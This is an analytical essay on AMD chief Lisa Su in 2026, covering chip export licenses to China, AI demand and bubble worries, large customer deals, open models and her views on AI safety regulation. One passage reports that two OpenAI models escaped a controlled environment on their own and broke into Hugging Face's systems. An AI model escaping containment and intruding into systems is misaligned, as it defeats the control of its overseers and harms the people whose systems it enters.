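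AMD accounted for at least 300,000 of the approved chips, about a third of the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists four AMD approvals of 75,000 chips each, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for DiDi and Kuaishou. A third is a large share for a company that sells far fewer accelerators than Nvidia. BIS may have limited how many chips a buyer could get from each supplier, which would help the smaller supplier. Nvidia had applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, but its approval was also for 75,000.

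Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Of the four, only Tencent is a known AMD buyer. The list does not by itself bar American companies from selling to its members, and the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, as Inquisitr noted.

The committee's suspicions about smuggling fronts concerned companies named in Nvidia's applications, but it said that both AMD and Nvidia rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. A rating that never varies suggests that neither company was using it to distinguish safer buyers from riskier ones.

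J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) quotes AMD's reply that it "complies with applicable US export control laws and regulations" and keeps "rigorous processes" to ensure this. The Commerce Department defended its licensing by pointing to the conditions in the January rule. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said BIS had rejected most of what companies asked for.

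Many of the chips approved for export may never have shipped. BIS marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated May 11, 2026, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told the committee that there had been "very few" shipments. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related chips in China, but later stopped shipping H200s there. The records do not show how many MI325X chips AMD delivered, if any.

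### Does the adoption argument extend to China?

Su had argued to the Senate that international partners would turn to rivals if they were refused American chips. The Trump administration extended this argument to China. Announcing the January rule, Kessler said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

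Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that this was a "fantasy". He said the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Much of the disagreement is about whether AMD's sales to Chinese companies take business from Huawei. If Huawei has chips to spare, each AMD sale takes a customer away from it and slows its progress, as Sacks hopes. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, AMD's sales don't reduce Huawei's, and the customers end up with more computing power. China then gets both American chips and a growing Chinese supplier.

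The license records suggest that China was short of AI chips. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips there in six months, so they probably expected to find buyers, and those buyers would have had less need for American chips if Huawei could supply enough. This fits Brad Smith's description of China's chips as scarce in 2025. The evidence is indirect, since sellers may apply for more than they expect to ship, and some buyers may want American chips because they are better, even when Huawei's are available.

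Some evidence also supports Su's side of the argument. The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that Huawei was rapidly closing the performance gap with its Ascend accelerators. Huawei's Ascend chips could run DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model from the day it was released in September 2025. Such work gives Huawei the kind of demanding use that Su says improves a rival's technology. But running a finished model does not show that Huawei's chips can replace American ones for training.

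It is also doubtful that more American sales would have prevented this. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that H200 sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. A government that blocks American chips it could have wants its own industry regardless of price or quality. Chinese buyers also have reason to keep a domestic supplier, because Washington allowed, blocked and again allowed the same class of chip within a few months of 2025.

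Su's support for open ecosystems also complicates the adoption argument, because technology that lets customers mix suppliers is easier to leave. A Chinese developer who learned on AMD's open software could switch to Huawei more easily than one who relied on Nvidia's proprietary tools, so AMD's sales would do less to keep China on American technology than the argument requires.

AMD's accelerator revenue from China is too small to strongly support another argument made for the sales, that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The $390 million from the MI308 was less than 4 percent of one quarter's revenue, and AMD kept growing when those sales stopped.

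The adoption argument is therefore much weaker for China than for Poland or India. Controls probably speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, but Beijing would have made those efforts anyway, and for now American sales would probably supply chips that Huawei cannot. The argument would be stronger if Huawei began to produce more good chips than Chinese companies wanted to buy, because American sales would then compete with Huawei's, and refusing them would deprive China of much less.

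## AI's promise, safety and pace: Su's position in 2026

On May 28, 2026, ten days after meeting He Lifeng in Beijing, Su gave the commencement address at MIT, where she had earned three degrees. She told the graduates that AI differs from the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing because it could speed up discovery in every field. Her main example was medicine, where no single doctor can hold all the knowledge that might help a patient. She also said that "AI cannot decide which problems are worth solving," and that it cannot make hard judgment calls with imperfect information or take responsibility for the outcome (Su, 2026, *Commencement address by Lisa Su ’90, SM ’91, PhD ’94*).

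Responsibility is a question of whom society should hold to account, and better AI would not change Su's answer. Her other two limits are claims about what AI can do. They could become false as AI improves, and she gave the graduates no evidence that they would continue to hold.

At London Tech Week on June 8, Su said AI was still "so so early", both in research on new models and in its use by scientists and businesses. To explain why every entrepreneur she meets wants more computing power, she said that "compute actually equates to intelligence", according to TechRadar's *AMD CEO Dr Lisa Su explains how tech will “solve some of* (2026). She added that no one type of chip suits every use, and that AI needs accelerators, ordinary processors and networking equipment. AMD sells all of these.

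The slogan has some truth in it, since developers have made models more capable by training them with more computing power. But in May 2025 Su told the Senate that "you can get a lot done" without the best chips. The slogan is also awkward for AMD, which wants to sell accelerators to China, because the more AI's intelligence depends on computing power, the stronger the security case for restricting that power.

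### Demand and talk of a bubble

Herrera (2026) reported in *AMD’s Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach* that Su expects the market for AMD's chips to reach $2 trillion by 2030. AMD's older forecast of $500 billion in 2028 covered only data center accelerators, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

At a press session in July, a reporter asked why AMD was so confident when companies had begun to limit their spending on AI. Su conceded that market forecasts are rarely exact, but said businesses that first used AI to cut costs were now using it to develop products, and that demand for AI grows as it becomes more useful. She added that customers have to plan chips, electricity and data centers years ahead, so AMD sees their plans early. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 published her answers in *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力* (2026).

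AMD also projected that 60 percent of the world's AI computing in 2026 would go to inference rather than training. Su attributed the shift to AI agents, which need computing power for each of the many steps in a task. The shift supports her case because inference reflects current use of AI, whereas companies train models expecting future use. But it does not show that the companies running the models charge enough to cover their costs.

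In Taipei on October 6, reporters asked Su about concerns that AI development had hit a bottleneck and that the industry was in a bubble. "I don't really believe that," she replied. A month later, after chip stocks had fallen sharply, she called the market "short-sighted" about AI and told investors to think in years rather than days. *AMD’s Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being “Short-Sighted” About AI* (Ehsan, 2026) lists new regulation and AMD's growing inventory among the risks that could still prove the market right.

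The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that global chip sales in August 2026 were 144 percent higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). In the same month, a leading index of chip stocks fell by about a third. Investors doubted that the growth would last, and high sales don't show that it will, because sales are also high at the top of a boom.

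### The customers behind the forecast

Much of AMD's expected growth depends on three customers. AMD (2025) announced on October 6 that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD (2026) announced a similar agreement with Meta on February 24, for up to 6 gigawatts, with shipments also due to start in the second half of 2026. On July 22, AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts, starting in the first half of 2027, and committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future".

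A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A customer that orders one gigawatt of accelerators is ordering about as many as that much power can run, so the number of chips depends on how much power each one draws. AMD did not specify in its announcements whether the figures include power for cooling and other equipment.

Su told the Financial Times that each gigawatt in the Meta deal was worth "double-digit billions", according to Entrepreneur India's *Meta Partners with AMD To Deploy 6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026). Even at $10 billion per gigawatt, the three agreements would bring AMD $140 billion if the customers bought everything. One gigawatt would bring in more than 25 times the $390 million that AMD earned from the MI308 in China in late 2025.

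OpenAI and Meta may also become part-owners of AMD. AMD gave each company a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million shares at a set price. Meta would pay one cent a share for a stake of about 10 percent, according to Chapman (2026). Meta gains this right in stages as it buys more chips, and only if AMD's share price reaches certain levels.

AMD's shares traded at about $644 on October 7, 2026, which would make 160 million of them worth about $103 billion. Chapman estimated that Meta's purchases could total at most $100 billion. If Meta bought that much and the share price held, the shares could therefore be worth as much as Meta paid for the chips. The warrant probably looked much less costly when AMD granted it, because the share price more than tripled between January and October.

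These terms make the orders weaker evidence against a bubble. A customer that earns shares in its supplier has a reason to buy more chips than it otherwise would, and Anthropic could spend AMD's $5 billion on AMD's products. However, Meta and OpenAI get their shares only as they buy chips. Su also said in July that total demand for the new accelerators had exceeded AMD's initial expectations and that the company was increasing production. When a reporter asked why Anthropic's terms differed from OpenAI's, she said every deal was different.

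AMD has also expanded its own work on AI models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026) reported that AMD agreed on September 28, 2026, to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in AMD stock. World Labs trains models on video and other data so that they learn how objects move in three dimensions, which could help robots. AMD's investment arm had already put money into World Labs more than once, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. The two companies had also started a technical partnership in 2025, according to Hinchliffe's *With AMD’s $8.2 billion World Labs deal* (2026).

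AMD had completed its purchase of World Labs by mid-November, and Fei-Fei Li, the AI researcher who co-founded World Labs, became AMD's chief scientist, reporting to Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Su said that the next generation of models would require hardware and software to work together much more closely. The purchase also gives the public more reason to ask her about model safety, because AMD now has a team of leading researchers and their models.

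### Open models after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled environment on their own and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Hugging Face used an open-weight model from a Chinese company to contain the breach. At the time, the White House was considering a ban on foreign open models. American AI companies were warning that Chinese developers copied their technology through distillation (training a model on the output of a better one) and released the resulting models with fewer safeguards.

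On July 23, at an AMD conference in San Francisco, Su spoke in favor of open models. "I think open source is a great thing," she told reporters, because it gives people "a level of transparency and control." She said open models "have a significant place in the ecosystem" and that the industry had to "make sure that we manage all pieces of that." Herrera took this to mean that she opposed a ban, which is a fair reading, though Su didn't comment directly on the White House's plans.

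The breach supports part of her argument. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can adapt it to an emergency without sending sensitive records to another firm. The models that caused the damage came from OpenAI, which keeps its most advanced models closed, so keeping a model closed does not make it safe.

But attackers value the same freedom. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, and others bought illicit access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

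These findings give only limited support to a ban. Criminals abroad would ignore an American law, and those who already have a model could keep their copies, while law-abiding companies like Hugging Face would lose a defensive tool. The case for restricting unreleased models is stronger. If a future open model made a much more dangerous kind of attack possible, nobody could recall it after release, so someone would have to test it beforehand. Su did not say who should do the testing.

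Vamsi Boppana, AMD's head of AI, was more specific. He told Fortune that open-source developers could build guardrails and "constitutions" (written principles for a model's behavior) into their models, which could then be "self-certified" without government regulation. *AMD’s Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) carried his remarks. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove the guardrails, and the original model's certificate would not cover the altered copies.

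AMD benefits from open models because companies that run their own models need chips, and because a wide choice of software makes it easier to switch from Nvidia. It also supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can profit whether open or closed models become dominant. Su's defense of open models fits AMD's interests, but AMD depends less on open models than a company that sells only to their users.

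### The Taipei remarks

Su was in Taipei on October 6 to visit AMD's suppliers when reporters asked her about calls by Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. Both men run companies that are buying AMD's accelerators by the gigawatt. Newtalk's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發 蘇姿丰：創新與安全可並行* (2026) has the fullest account of her reply.

Su said that anyone introducing a new technology has to bring it to market quickly and make it safe, and that doing both at once is entirely possible. She did not endorse a slowdown. Competition was still intense, she said, so companies had to cooperate on safety while continuing to innovate as fast as they could. She thought it most important that they "work together as an ecosystem" and learn from one another.

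Newtalk also reported Su as saying that the industry must be aware of the harm any new technology might do, and that it had a lot of work ahead on safety. *AMD’s chief says demand is outrunning supply* (Stan, 2026) gave a more optimistic version, in which Su called AI "incredibly good for the world" and did not believe it would harm people, though others in the industry had suggested it might. Su was probably rejecting the most serious warnings about AI while accepting that it could have some bad effects. Newtalk's version still goes further than her 2025 opening statement to the Senate, which did not discuss harm from AI systems.

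Speed and safety are compatible up to a point. A company can test a model while its engineers prepare the release, and it can give its safety researchers more computing power. But speed and safety conflict when a test reveals a problem just before a launch, or when the safeguard is to wait. Su did not say which should take priority in those cases.

Amodei proposed this kind of safeguard in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his proposed law, AI companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. A company that has to wait 60 days is not innovating as fast as it can, so it could not fully follow both Su's formula and Amodei's plan. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI. According to Transformer's *The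 strongest AI bills yet* (2026), one of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Su made her Taipei remarks before Amodei published his plan, and they are not a verdict on it or on the bills.

AMD has a lot to lose from a sudden slowdown. Su said in Taipei that demand exceeded supply and would stay very high for years, and that AMD would substantially increase supply in 2027. AMD pays for production in advance, so a drop in orders could leave it with unsold chips. The danger is smaller if a slowdown applies only to building stronger models. Customers would still need accelerators to run their existing models, though they would have less reason to keep expanding.

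### The Super Intelligence Force

Su told the reporters that she had attended a White House AI summit hosted by President Trump the week before. She called his administration's new Super Intelligence Force an important step forward. In her view, AI is so powerful that the leading companies need to coordinate, and the Force would help them do so.

The administration had named four officials to lead the Force only days earlier. According to Stan, the body has no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government. Unless Congress gives it powers, it cannot itself order a company to hand over a model for testing, delay a release or pay a fine. It can bring companies together, but any agreement will be voluntary.

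The Force's leaders may have more influence through their other jobs. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and runs its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies therefore have a good reason to respond when he contacts them, though the FTC, not the Force, has the power to investigate them.

### Cooperation and enforcement

Stan contrasted Su's position with European law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand evaluations of AI models before release, restrict access to them, and fine their providers 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law targets model providers, so it has mattered more to AMD's customers than to AMD, although the World Labs purchase could change that.

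Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, said in September that self-regulation does not work. He also suggested that the industry's safety warnings may be partly meant to attract investors. That suggestion doesn't fit Su very well, since she plays down the dangers. His point about self-regulation is a more serious objection to her position, because in Taipei she named no regulator and did not say what should happen to a company that refuses to cooperate.

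According to Stan's headline, Su said AI "should police itself", but her reported remarks did not go that far. In Taipei, she did not reject regulation, and in 2025 she had told the Senate that she supported NIST standards and thoughtful federal rules. It is also too early to say that Europe's approach works better. The Commission's powers were two months old when Su spoke, and officials can have the power to fine a company without knowing which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

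That lack of knowledge is the best reason for cooperation. After the July breach, OpenAI had records of what its models did, and Hugging Face had records of what happened inside its own systems. Other companies could learn how to prevent a similar attack only if both shared what they knew. As Brad Smith had told the Senate, even the industry did not agree on how to test for AI's risks. A law written before there is agreement could require the wrong tests, while companies that share their results can correct mistakes in weeks.

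Cooperation is much less reliable when safety costs a company sales. Su described the competition as intense, and a company that delays a model for three months may lose customers to a rival that does not. Each company will therefore keep a promise to wait only while it trusts the others to do the same. Rivals that agree to delay their products may also break competition law, and the Super Intelligence Force has no authority to exempt them.

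A regulator could solve that problem by holding every company to the same rule. Companies could still develop the tests together, and the government could then make them compulsory. Su has supported joint development of tests since her 2025 testimony on NIST, but she did not call for compulsory tests in her Taipei remarks.
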